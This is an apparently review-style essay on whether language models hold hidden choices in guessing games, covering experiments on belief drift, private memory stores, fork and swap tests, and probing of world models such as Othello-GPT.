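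The reference objects may also cause problems. The list ranks a television as heavier than a bicycle, but many televisions now weigh less than many bicycles. A player thinking of a 9-kilogram object could truthfully call it heavier than a 6-kilogram television and lighter than a 12-kilogram bicycle, but those answers would conflict under the list's order.

A model can pass by checking its earlier answers carefully, as Shanahan and colleagues describe, so the 27 trials that GPT-4o passed don't show that it had chosen an object in advance.

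### A number trick

The last of the three games is a trick from mentalism, the branch of stage magic that imitates mind-reading. The user asks the model to think of four numbers without revealing them and to rearrange and discard them step by step. At the end, the one number left must equal a number that the model set aside earlier. With the starting numbers 3, 8, 5 and 1, the corrected version of the routine might go as follows:

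1. Repeat the four numbers: 3 8 5 1 3 8 5 1.
2. Move the first two to the end: 5 1 3 8 5 1 3 8.
3. Insert the first three somewhere in the middle of the rest: 8 5 5 1 3 1 3 8.
4. Set the first number, 8, aside: 5 5 1 3 1 3 8.
5. Insert the first number somewhere in the middle: 5 1 5 3 1 3 8.
6. Discard the first two: 5 3 1 3 8.
7. Move the first number to the end, seven times: 1 3 8 5 3.
8. Discard the second number and move the first to the end, four times: 8.

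Repeating the sequence puts a copy of every number four places away from it. After step 3, the two copies of one number are at the front and the end. The front copy is set aside, and the remaining steps always preserve the other. This works for any starting numbers and for all the random variations the routine allows.

Most models failed when they had to give the two numbers without reasoning first. Llama 3.1 405B did best, with a matching pair in 39 of 150 trials, while GPT-4o-mini and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had none. Reasoning models did better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials, o3-mini in 145 and QwQ-32B in 135, though o1-mini succeeded in only 75 and o4-mini in 54.

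The first version of the paper reported far lower scores for the same reasoning models, with 59 successes for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 for o3-mini. Its routine contained a counting error. Discarding c numbers in step 6 leaves 7 − c, but the last step was to discard another 7 − c, which leaves none. The later version changes this to 6 − c, which leaves one. The correction probably explains much of the improvement, so the earlier scores are poor evidence about memory.

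Huang and colleagues don't regard the new scores as evidence of latent state persistence, their term for holding a hidden variable without writing it down. They argue that the reasoning text serves as a scratchpad and so bypasses the problem. The set-up calls for even more caution, because the experimenters again wrote every reply before the last one, including "Okay! I've got 4 numbers." When a reasoning model generated its first token, the whole routine was already in its context. It could choose four numbers then, work through the steps and report the result, or it could infer that the two numbers must match and name any number twice. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that the model chose numbers at the start, or that its scratchpad carried anything from one turn to the next.

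Failure is just as ambiguous, because a model that answers without reasoning has to do eight operations while computing only a few tokens, and it could fail at that even if the four numbers were written in the prompt. GPT-4.1 often declined to answer because the conversation contained no numbers. Huang and colleagues count this as a mistake, but if they are right that the model never chose any numbers, GPT-4.1 was right to object.

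Later studies have changed the games rather than repeated all three. In *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game*, Hoza (2025) found that results depended significantly on the model and the prompt's wording. Baldelli and colleagues (2026) used Hangman to compare agents with and without a private store. Two other studies from 2026 returned to the secret choice itself and reached different conclusions about what a model's changing answers mean.

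### Belief drift

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave one model a list of ten numbers or ten named things, labelled 0 to 9, and told it to choose one secretly. Another model tried to guess the choice by asking yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked the first model there which label it had chosen. The main game did not include this question, so it could not influence later turns.

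They call a change in the named label "drift", and the drift rate is the number of changes divided by the number of turns.

| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 22.6% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 28.6% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54.3% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12.3% |
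| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71.2% | 33.4% |

GPT-4o changed the secret it named at least once in almost every game, but a model that checked the transcripts found no contradictions in GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers. Shanahan and colleagues would predict this result.

Luo and colleagues treat the probabilities of the ten labels as the model's "internal belief state" and conclude that its hidden goal shifts during the game. They are interested in chatbots that play a character over a long conversation, and argue that a character whose aims silently change doesn't really have the traits it displays, even if everything it says is consistent. They also report that the choice stays stable if the context states it.

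The researchers set the temperature to 0 so that random sampling wouldn't change the answers. Some providers didn't allow this for reasoning models, so some of the drift in those rows may be due to chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models drift because they overthink a simple task. If the system discards a model's earlier reasoning, the model may instead be making a new choice each time it reasons.

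Shkolnikov objects that the word "drift" implies the model had already made a choice that could change. The question about the selected label adds tokens to the conversation, and the model's answer reflects its state after reading them. Treating that answer as an earlier choice is the error of deferred commitment. Luo and colleagues asked the same question each time, so the question alone can't explain why the answers changed. In Shkolnikov's account, the turns in between changed the model's state, so its answers could change even if it had made no earlier choice.

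### Runs that start from the same state

Shkolnikov's preprint tests this account on two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt contained a list of ten options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The software then inserted "DONE" as the model's reply, followed by five yes-or-no questions with scripted answers. At six points it saved the model's state, asked "Which option did you choose?" in a separate branch, and measured the probability of each of the ten labels as the answer.

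Every run of one game contains the same tokens up to "DONE", so the model's state at that point is the same in every run and can't explain why later answers differ. No measurement is needed to show this. The reply "DONE" is also not evidence that the model made a choice, because the prompt requires that reply.

Shkolnikov found that the models' answers were spread over the ten options. But when the system prompt stated the choice, for instance "Your secret choice for this game is index 8," the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When asked for the value behind the label instead, both models named the correct one in all 160 cases.

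In another condition, the sampler picked an option and the software added it to the conversation. The models' later answers agreed with that option in about 99% of branches. A random draw can therefore become a lasting choice once it is in the conversation.

The same was true of the reasons the models gave. After the sampler selected an option, the models gave explanations that fitted it, although no reason had influenced the draw. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, such as the option having an even number, the models gave that reason. So a fluent explanation is no better evidence of an earlier choice than the answer itself.

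In the same experiment, when no choice was stated, the named option changed between probes much as Luo and colleagues had found. This drift fell to essentially zero when a choice was stated. In both studies, then, the models could keep to a secret that was in their context.

Some of the changes may even be sensible. In one example game, the scripted answers eliminate every option except 8. A model that names option 3 early on and option 8 at the end would count as drifting, but it may have followed the clues. Such a change is good evidence for the in-context claim but no evidence for a hidden choice.

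These results come from two mid-sized models. Shkolnikov registered the design of this experiment before collecting the reported data. Shkolnikov had to collect data again for part of the comparison with Luo and colleagues because the first attempt used a more forceful instruction from their other game. Shkolnikov also retracted an earlier interpretation because the analysis had matched records incorrectly across conditions. Neither correction affects the main comparison, which used neutral questions.

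### What identical states leave open

The argument excludes a choice that differs between runs with the same tokens, but not one that the tokens fix for every run. For example, a model's weights might always lead it to play "planet" after the same opening. Such a choice would support the in-context claim but not the beyond-transcript claim.

Whether models make choices of this kind is an empirical question that the argument about identical states can't settle. The spread of answers in Shkolnikov's experiment is evidence that those two models don't, since they reported a stated choice almost perfectly and should have been able to report a settled one. The drift that Luo and colleagues measured also suggests that models don't make such choices. At temperature 0, the weights and the opening fix the first label a model names. If that label were a lasting choice, the model should have named it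 again later, but in most games it named another. Neither result rules out a choice that is present in the activations but doesn't show up in the model's answers, so researchers have to look for one in the activations directly.

A steady answer wouldn't show that the model had made a secret choice either, because such a choice has to control the answers during the game as well as the reveal at the end. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on 1,009 game dialogues to keep its probabilities for the ten labels close to those at the first probe. The drift rate fell from 36.8% to 14.0%, but the checking model found contradictions in the yes-or-no answers of every game, both before and after training. The model had learned to name the same number more consistently, but not to answer questions as if it had that number.

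The argument also assumes that nobody has altered the model's state. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence (2026)* describes experiments in which this assumption is false. The researchers steered models by changing their activations directly while the models processed descriptions of two meaningless "zones". They then turned the steering off and asked the models to choose a zone. The steering still shifted the choice when the text was identical, because its effects remained in the key-value cache. This happened even when the descriptions were empty.

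In these altered runs, the model made different choices after identical transcripts because its stored state differed. A difference in a plain transformer's cache can therefore change its choices even when the text is the same. In an ordinary guessing game, the cache differs only when the text does.

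## Giving a model a private store and testing whether it uses it

In Shkolnikov's experiments, models stayed almost perfectly consistent with a secret stated in their context. A chatbot that writes its secret in a private store, hidden from the user, and reads it back on every turn should therefore be able to host a guessing game. Baldelli and colleagues built agents with this kind of store and used a fork test to compare them with agents without one.

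The experiments used four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. Every combination of model, agent and game ran for 50 episodes at temperature 0.3.

In Hangman, the model chooses a word and a simple program guesses letters, favouring common ones. In the Diagnosis Simulator, which imitates an exercise for medical students, the model chooses a disease and the program asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms from a medical dataset.

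### One forked game

In one Hangman game, GPT-OSS-120B had a private note containing the word "planet". The program had guessed D, A and T, so the board showed `_ _ a _ _ t` and the player had five lives left. The researchers forked the conversation at this point, after four turns, counting the opening request.

The program asks for the word in one copy and asks a yes-or-no question about a different candidate in each of five other copies. The candidates are the revealed word and four other words that fit the board, such as "peanut", "chalet", "claret" and "quaint".

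If the model reveals "planet", the game has one of five outcomes:

- **Self-consistent:** the model says yes to "planet" and no to the other four.
- **Over-confirmation:** it says yes to "planet" and to at least one other word.
- **State substitution:** it says no to "planet" and yes to another word.
- **All denial:** it says no to all five.
- **Leakage:** the word "planet" had already appeared in the public conversation. The game then counts as a failure, whatever the model answers in the copies.

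A model without a stored word rarely passes by luck, because each copy has no access to the others' answers. If the model answers yes to each candidate with the same probability q, it passes with probability q(1 − q)⁴. This is at most 8.2%, or about four games in 50, when q = 1/5.

### Scores with and without a store

The agents without a private store saw only the public conversation, because the researchers deleted the model's reasoning after each turn. Another group of agents got all their earlier reasoning back on every turn.

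The memory agents instead kept a short private note with sections for goals, facts and current observations. "Autonomous" agents decided when to change the note. Fixed-step agents, which the paper calls workflow agents, updated it after every reply. The model received the reasoning and reply it had just produced, then revised the note. The researchers tried three editing tools. One rewrote the whole note, another patched passages, and the third added and deleted lines.

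The last group used four existing retrieval memory systems: Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS. They save information from long conversations and put relevant items back into the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of self-consistent games. Ranges cover the four retrieval memories or the three editing tools.

| Agent | Hangman: GPT-OSS 20B / 120B | Hangman: Qwen3 32B / 235B | Diagnosis: GPT-OSS 20B / 120B | Diagnosis: Qwen3 32B / 235B |
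|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private store | 2 / 12 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 26 | 12 / 14 |
| Retrieval memories | 0–6 / 6–14 | 2–6 / 2–8 | 0–4 / 2–50 | 8–20 / 6–28 |
| Retained reasoning | 94 / 82 | 94 / 98 | 66 / 54 | 16 / 82 |
| Autonomous note | 26–50 / 42–72 | 6–12 / 74–92 | 42–56 / 50–68 | 10–14 / 26–34 |
| Fixed-step note | 30–76 / 84–98 | 76–92 / 100 | 44–70 / 90–96 | 16–20 / 52–56 |

On Hangman, agents without a store did about as well as guessing. Fixed-step agents that rewrote the whole note passed 76% to 100% of their games, depending on the model. The note usually took fewer than 100 tokens, while retained reasoning took roughly ten times as many.

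The timing of the fork made little difference. When the researchers forked GPT-OSS-120B's Hangman games after two, four, six or eight turns, the fixed-step agent passed 96% to 98% of them and the agent without a store passed 8% to 18%. With retained reasoning, the model scored 94% to 100% in these runs, although it had scored 82% in the main experiment. With 50 games per condition, differences of about ten points may well be due to chance.

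A model may fail to use a private store even when it has one. On Hangman, Qwen3-32B passed at most 12% of games when it had to decide when to update its note, but at least 76% when the update was a fixed step. The most likely explanation is that in the first case it often failed to save the word. Baldelli and colleagues say the autonomous agents had trouble combining reasoning with choosing a tool.

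Baldelli and colleagues also saw a commercial chatbot lose a secret between turns. In November 2025 they played Hangman with Gemini 3, which shows users a summary of its reasoning. In the first turn, the summary gave the secret word as "GALAXY". When they asked whether the word contained an A, the new summary gave it as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A.

### What the retrieval memories contained

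The retrieval memories failed on Hangman because the secret word was never stored in them. Baldelli and colleagues printed the contents of each store just before the fork. In one game, Mem0 had recorded that the user wanted to guess H, B and I, that there were six lives, and that the word had to be in lowercase. A-Mem had the rules and the guesses, and MemoryOS had the questions and the model's public replies, but none of the stores contained a secret word.

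If the model picked a word, it did so in its hidden reasoning. The retrieval memories stored only public dialogue, so no search of them could have found the word.

Baldelli and colleagues conclude that retrieving past context is different from maintaining a state. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the two kinds of memory received different material. When the fixed-step agents updated their memory, they could draw on the model's private reasoning and were instructed to save whatever would help later. A retrieval memory given the same reasoning and instructions might also have saved "planet". The experiment does show that a memory of the public conversation can't replace a private store.

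### Passing without a stored secret

Mem0's result with GPT-OSS-120B on the Diagnosis Simulator fits this account least well. The model passed 50% of the games with Mem0 and 26% with no store. Both figures are far above the 8.2% it could reach by saying yes to every candidate with equal probability.

A model can pass without storing anything if it settles on the same disease in every copy. The visible symptoms make this easier by ruling out many diseases and making some of the rest more likely. A model may also favour particular diseases. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, strongly favoured sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, when asked to reveal the disease. If the symptoms fit sarcoidosis, the model may name it in one copy, confirm it in another and reject the alternatives without having chosen it earlier. This would support the in-context claim but not the beyond-transcript claim.

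A preference alone isn't enough to pass, though. On Hangman, the same model preferred "planet" even more strongly, but without a store it passed only 12% of games. It often said yes to several plausible words. In the Diagnosis Simulator, its usual mistake was to deny every candidate.

The score therefore also depends on a model's tendency to answer yes, which any extra text in the prompt could change. MemoryOS lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the Diagnosis Simulator from 26% to 2%, a drop as large as the gain from Mem0. Neither system was designed to store a disease the model had chosen privately. In one diagnosis game with Qwen3-235B, Mem0 stored only one line, which was about not smoking.

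Chance may also have contributed. Mem0 passed 25 games and the agent without a store passed 13. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time in a single comparison, but the study makes 32 comparisons between a retrieval memory and an agent without a store.

Asking for the disease in many copies of each game would help explain the result. If the model named sarcoidosis in nearly every copy, and did so in most games with similar symptoms, its preferences and the transcript would explain the agreement. The protocol included only one reveal per game, so it can't show this.

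### Failing with a stored secret

Qwen3-32B had the opposite result. With all its earlier reasoning available, it passed 94% of Hangman games but only 16% of diagnosis games. The fixed-step note didn't help with diagnosis either. The model could clearly keep a secret word in Hangman, so a general inability to use a private store can't explain its failures in diagnosis.

These failures often happened because the model leaked the name of the disease in its public replies before anyone asked for it. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model favour openness over the game's rules, but they didn't test this. The instructions may also have contributed, because they invited the model to add a short running summary after each answer, and a summary of symptoms is a natural place to mention a diagnosis.

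A low score doesn't show that an agent has no stored state. To pass, an agent has to save the secret, use it, and keep it out of the conversation, and a private store provides the means for only the first two. An agent could store "sarcoidosis" correctly, read it back every turn, and still fail by printing it in the conversation.

### What a swap test would add

For GPT-OSS-120B on Hangman, the gap between 12% without a store and 98% with the best fixed-step note is strong evidence that the note mattered. The model and its preference for "planet" were the same in both conditions. But the agents with notes also had different instructions, and a model may answer more carefully just because its prompt contains a note. The fork test also doesn't score the answers to the letter guesses, so an agent could pass even if it put a letter in the wrong place.

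A swap test would directly check whether the model uses the content of the note. In the game above, a researcher could change only the word "planet" to "peanut" in the private note, then ask whether the word contains a U. Both words fit the board and every other line of the note. The answer should be no if the note says "planet", and yes, in fifth place, if it says "peanut".

The test also needs a control in which the researcher changes something irrelevant, to check that editing the store doesn't itself disturb the answers. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) describes such a design for facts about people. Deleting the record that Emma lives in Chicago should leave the question "Where does Emma live?" with no answer. In the control, the answer should stay the same after a change to an unrelated record.

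Baldelli and colleagues didn't swap their agents' notes. Several other experiments from 2026 did swap, edit or delete text an agent relied on, but none used a secret the agent had chosen itself.

### Exchanging an agent's reasoning

An experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) comes closest to a swap test. A model had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. The opening message listed which files were locked. Later messages stated that a file's lock had been switched but not whether the file was now locked, so the model had to work that out from the history.

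The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. They had the model write its reasoning for each history, then swapped the reasoning within each pair. In the main set of pairs, the file stayed locked or unlocked throughout.

Using its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked and never when it was locked. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, did the same in 41 of 104 pairs. When the researchers kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the decision changed in at most two pairs.

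Here the actions followed the exchanged reasoning even though the visible history contradicted it. This is a harder test than swapping "planet" for "peanut", since both words fit the board. However, the model read the exchanged reasoning immediately before acting, so the experiment doesn't show that a note from an earlier turn would have as much influence.

When the researchers edited only the explicit statements about the lock, the decision changed in just one pair, presumably because the rest of the reasoning still contained a plan to move the file or leave it. So if a researcher running a swap test changes one word of a long note and sees no effect, they can't conclude that the model ignores the note.

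The effect wasn't universal either. In other pairs, where the lock had been switched once since the opening message, Qwen3-8B still followed the exchanged reasoning, but the exchange changed little for Qwen3.5-9B.

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested notes left over from earlier turns. In some cases, a note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 such cases when the note was in its prompt and in 10 when it wasn't, so the outdated note clearly influenced the model's actions.

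In episodes of eight turns, keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt made little difference if the model reasoned again before each action. Qwen3-8B broke the locking rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it didn't reason, and in 1.4% to 2.3% when it did, whether or not its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. The visible history always determines which files are locked, so the model can work that out again. In Hangman, keeping the reasoning made the difference between failing and passing, because the model can't recover a randomly chosen word from the visible history once the reasoning is gone.

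### Deleting and transplanting memories

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, edited memories that agents had built up over many hours. They put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task. Every hour, the software cleared each agent's conversation and reset the island, but kept the text files in which the agent had recorded events and techniques.

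The researchers then gave the agents an hour to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers. To build more, an agent has to use the fact that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. Eight of the 13 agents built more than two towers, compared with two of 13 new agents that used the same model but had empty memory files.

When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, but its scores on three other tasks didn't change. This suggests that the missing information caused the drop, since the other scores would probably have changed too if editing the files had disrupted the agent more generally. Two towers is also exactly what we would expect from the supply of blocks.

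When Cloos and colleagues erased a second agent's false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, its score for building a tall tower went up. When they erased a third agent's technique for throwing blocks while jumping, its time to land a block on the island's highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. They edited only these three agents, which they had selected for the purpose, and ran each task five times per condition. The effects are large, but they don't show how often an agent's memories control what it does.

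A transplant comes closer to a full exchange. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated society of 50 agents, each with a fixed character description and a memory that it wrote itself. The researchers copied agents at set times and tested the copies outside the simulation, so that the tests couldn't affect later events.

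In 20 pairs of agents, the researchers gave one agent the other's accumulated memory. On average, the recipient's measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Exchanging the character descriptions instead had a slightly smaller effect. Because each type of exchange moved the recipient more than halfway, the two sources probably overlap, since an agent that writes its memories in character also records something of that character. The measure covers behaviour in general, so it can't show whether a particular memory controlled a particular answer.

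### When the content of a memory makes no difference

Other agents seem to benefit from having a memory without using what is in it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, studied four systems that store experience from earlier tasks. Some of this experience is stored as full records of successful attempts, and some is condensed into short lessons. The researchers emptied these memories, scrambled them, or replaced them with irrelevant text.

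Damaging the full records lowered success rates on most tasks, while damaging the lessons usually had little effect. In ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons, removing them lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols made almost no difference.

Performance fell when the lessons were deleted, but almost any block of text in their place worked about as well. A deletion test alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the agent used the lessons. For this reason, a swap test should replace one meaningful note with another and check that the answer changes in the predicted direction.

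These results don't contradict the tower experiment. Zhao and colleagues found that many lessons were too vague to guide an action, and that on some tasks the model's general knowledge was enough. But the rock technique was a specific fact about an unfamiliar world, and in Hangman the model can get the secret word only from the store. A store's contents should matter most when neither the weights nor the visible text can supply the same information.

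Success rates are also a coarse measure, because two different lessons might lead an agent to take different steps and still succeed equally often. A small change in the success rate therefore doesn't prove that the lesson had no effect on behaviour.

### Answering from notes alone

In all these experiments except the tower-building tasks, the model had other relevant text besides its stored notes. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) took that text away to make models forget as people do. They gave ten memory tasks to nine models and 50 people. With the material in their prompts, the models were nearly perfect and could repeat lists of 20 digits, while people managed 6.88 on average.

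The researchers then built an agent called Compactor, in which the model first reads the material and writes at most four labelled notes. A fresh call to the model then receives only the notes and the question. The limit of four comes from a common estimate of how many items people can hold in working memory, but it restricts only the number of notes, not their length.

Compactor's scores were closer to human scores on many tasks, particularly on lists of digits, but its mistakes were different. It often stopped early, giving 3 1 0 3 4 for the list 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 94.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for people. This would be expected if the notes left out the end of the list, because the second call had no other source for it.

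For random digits, a correct answer has to come from the notes or a lucky guess. But some questions were about Wikipedia passages, which a model may have seen in training, so it could answer them from its weights. A notes-only test therefore needs material the model can't already know.

This design measures whether the notes contain enough information, not whether a model would use them if it also had the original text. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) argue that an agent which has been waiting for something should be able to resume its work from a short note to itself instead of its full history. In a small simulated trial at the software company Corvic, they found that a note could replace the history only when it listed the facts the agent needed.

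## Probing for structure computed from the visible tokens

A plain transformer can't retain information that its tokens don't determine, but it may still use a list of chess moves to compute a position that the text never states. Researchers look for such a position in the activations. Because these almost always preserve the moves in some form, researchers have to test whether the network has converted the moves into a position and whether it uses that position.

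### What the in-context claim requires

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the question into conditions that an experiment can check. Suppose a network reads the moves of a board game and predicts the next one. Its early layers, f₁, turn the moves x into activations z, and its later layers, f₂, turn z into a prediction y. The network contains a model of the board if some simple function g reads the position from the activations:

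g(f₁(x)) = the actual position, for every game x.

The function g has to be simple, such as a weighted sum of the activations, because a complicated g could compute the position from the moves by itself. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. If the input were a diagram of the board instead of a list of moves, the position would be in the activations because it was in the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function reads it from the input x, and "emergent" only if no equally simple function reads it from the output y, since a network that has to output the position must first represent it.

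The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Researchers have trained linear probes that can read a city's approximate location from a language model's activations. But counts of which words occur near each other already contain some geographic information, so the network may have added little.

A representation can also be present without affecting the output. A world model is "causal" only if some aspect of the output depends on the represented situation in the expected way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing this neuron at 1 made the network write favourable text, and fixing it at 0 made it write unfavourable text.

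Good performance is not one of the conditions, because a program could play perfect noughts and crosses by looking up moves in a table of all possible games, without representing the board.

### The board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move flips every opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

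Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token named a square, and the training data included neither the rules nor a board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was then 0.02%, so the model can't have relied on memorised games.

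They then probed for the board:

1. Run the model on part of a game and record the activations at the latest move.
2. Label the activations with the true contents of a square: empty, black or white.
3. Train a probe on 80% of these examples to predict the label.
4. Measure its errors on the other 20%.
5. Repeat the procedure with an untrained network.

The untrained network receives the same moves, so it provides a baseline for how much a probe can extract before the network is trained. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified about 26% of squares in the untrained network but only 1.7% at the best layer of the trained one. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, always misclassified at least 20%.

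Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had been trained to predict the wrong property. When they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so converting it into a colour requires combining it with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can do. A probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong property to test for, even though the information is present in a simple form.

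The real test of learning is whether probes can recover the discs' colours, because their success at detecting occupied squares is not evidence of learning. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied exactly when its name appears in the moves or it is one of the four that start full, and a linear function of the input can compute that. Nanda and colleagues found that the model had this information within its first layer.

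Li, Hopkins and colleagues also changed the model's internal representation of the board. They chose one square and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old position. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's top predictions and counted the mismatches.

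Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edit also worked for positions that no legal game could reach, where it reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. In each case, the model's predictions followed the altered board rather than the one implied by the moves in its context. As with the steered models that chose between two "zones", the researchers created this mismatch themselves, so it isn't evidence that the model ordinarily carries hidden state.

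The model's board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has simpler methods for positions with few empty squares. But editing the board representation late in the game still worked, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to use several methods at once.

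Othello-GPT is a small network trained only on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, and similar board features across the models. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network, but both studies used the same game.

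### Beliefs about something hidden

The moves of an Othello game determine the board position. Other texts leave the situation uncertain, so a good predictor needs a probability for each possibility. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

Suppose that machine A prints a 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise a 0, while machine B prints a 1 with probability 0.2. A coin toss decides which machine runs, and the observer sees only the digits. After one 1, the probability that A is running is

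(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

After a second 1, it is

(0.82 × 0.9) / (0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95.

The digits fully determine an ideal predictor's belief about which machine is running. Two copies of the predictor that have both read "1 1" assign probability 0.95 to machine A, even if one of them is reading the output of B. Although the belief is about something hidden in the world, the predictor computes it entirely from visible tokens, so in the earlier notation it adds 0 bits to the transcript.

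Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers compute such beliefs. The processes they studied have hidden states that change over time. If η is the current list of probabilities, the belief after token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from a given hidden state to another or staying in the same one. Dividing by the denominator, which is the sum of the entries in the numerator, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The two-machine example is the special case in which the hidden state never changes.

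A belief can contain more than the probabilities of the next token. One of their processes repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "0 1" can be sure that the random digit comes next. After "1 0", it is equally likely that the 0 was the random digit and another 0 follows, or that the 0 began a new cycle and a 1 follows. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either pair, but "0 0" can follow "0 1" and can't follow "1 0". A model trained to predict only the next digit might treat the two pairs as the same, or it might keep them apart because the difference matters for predicting later digits.

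The first experiment used a process with three hidden states. A belief assigns a probability to each state, and the three probabilities add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the tokens and fitted a linear map from its 64 final activations to the three probabilities. When plotted, the map's outputs closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the match isn't an accident of fitting 64 numbers.

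For this process, however, differences in belief closely match differences in the next-token predictions. It is therefore a weak case under the "emergent" condition, because much of the belief can be inferred from the output. A second process avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of these states in the activations. These matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next output. They appeared when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, but not in the last layer alone, where they are no longer needed.

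The researchers read beliefs from the activations but did not alter a belief to see whether the predictions changed accordingly, so these experiments don't establish the causal condition. In a 2024 forum post with the same title, they also acknowledge that they had not tested whether the network carries out the updating rule itself. All the processes they used were tiny compared with natural language.

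### How transformers keep track of a shuffle

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't use a separate layer to update the position after each move of a long game. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied what transformers do instead, using a task like following shuffled cups. If the cups start as A B C, swapping the first two gives B A C, and then swapping the last two gives B C A.

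They trained models from two older open families, Pythia and GPT-2, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to output the correct order after every step. Since that order is the state itself, finding it in the activations would not be a discovery under the "emergent" condition. They wanted to find out how the models compute it.

The researchers found two methods. In one, the associative algorithm, the model combines neighbouring steps and then combines the results, which works because a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). After layer l, the activations at a given position hold the joint effect of the last 2ˡ steps, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps.

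The parity-associative algorithm begins with a shortcut based on the fact that any rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, never both. Counting the odd rearrangements in the sequence therefore shows whether the final order is even or odd, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects. The model does this within a few layers, then works out which of the remaining orders is correct by combining steps much as before.

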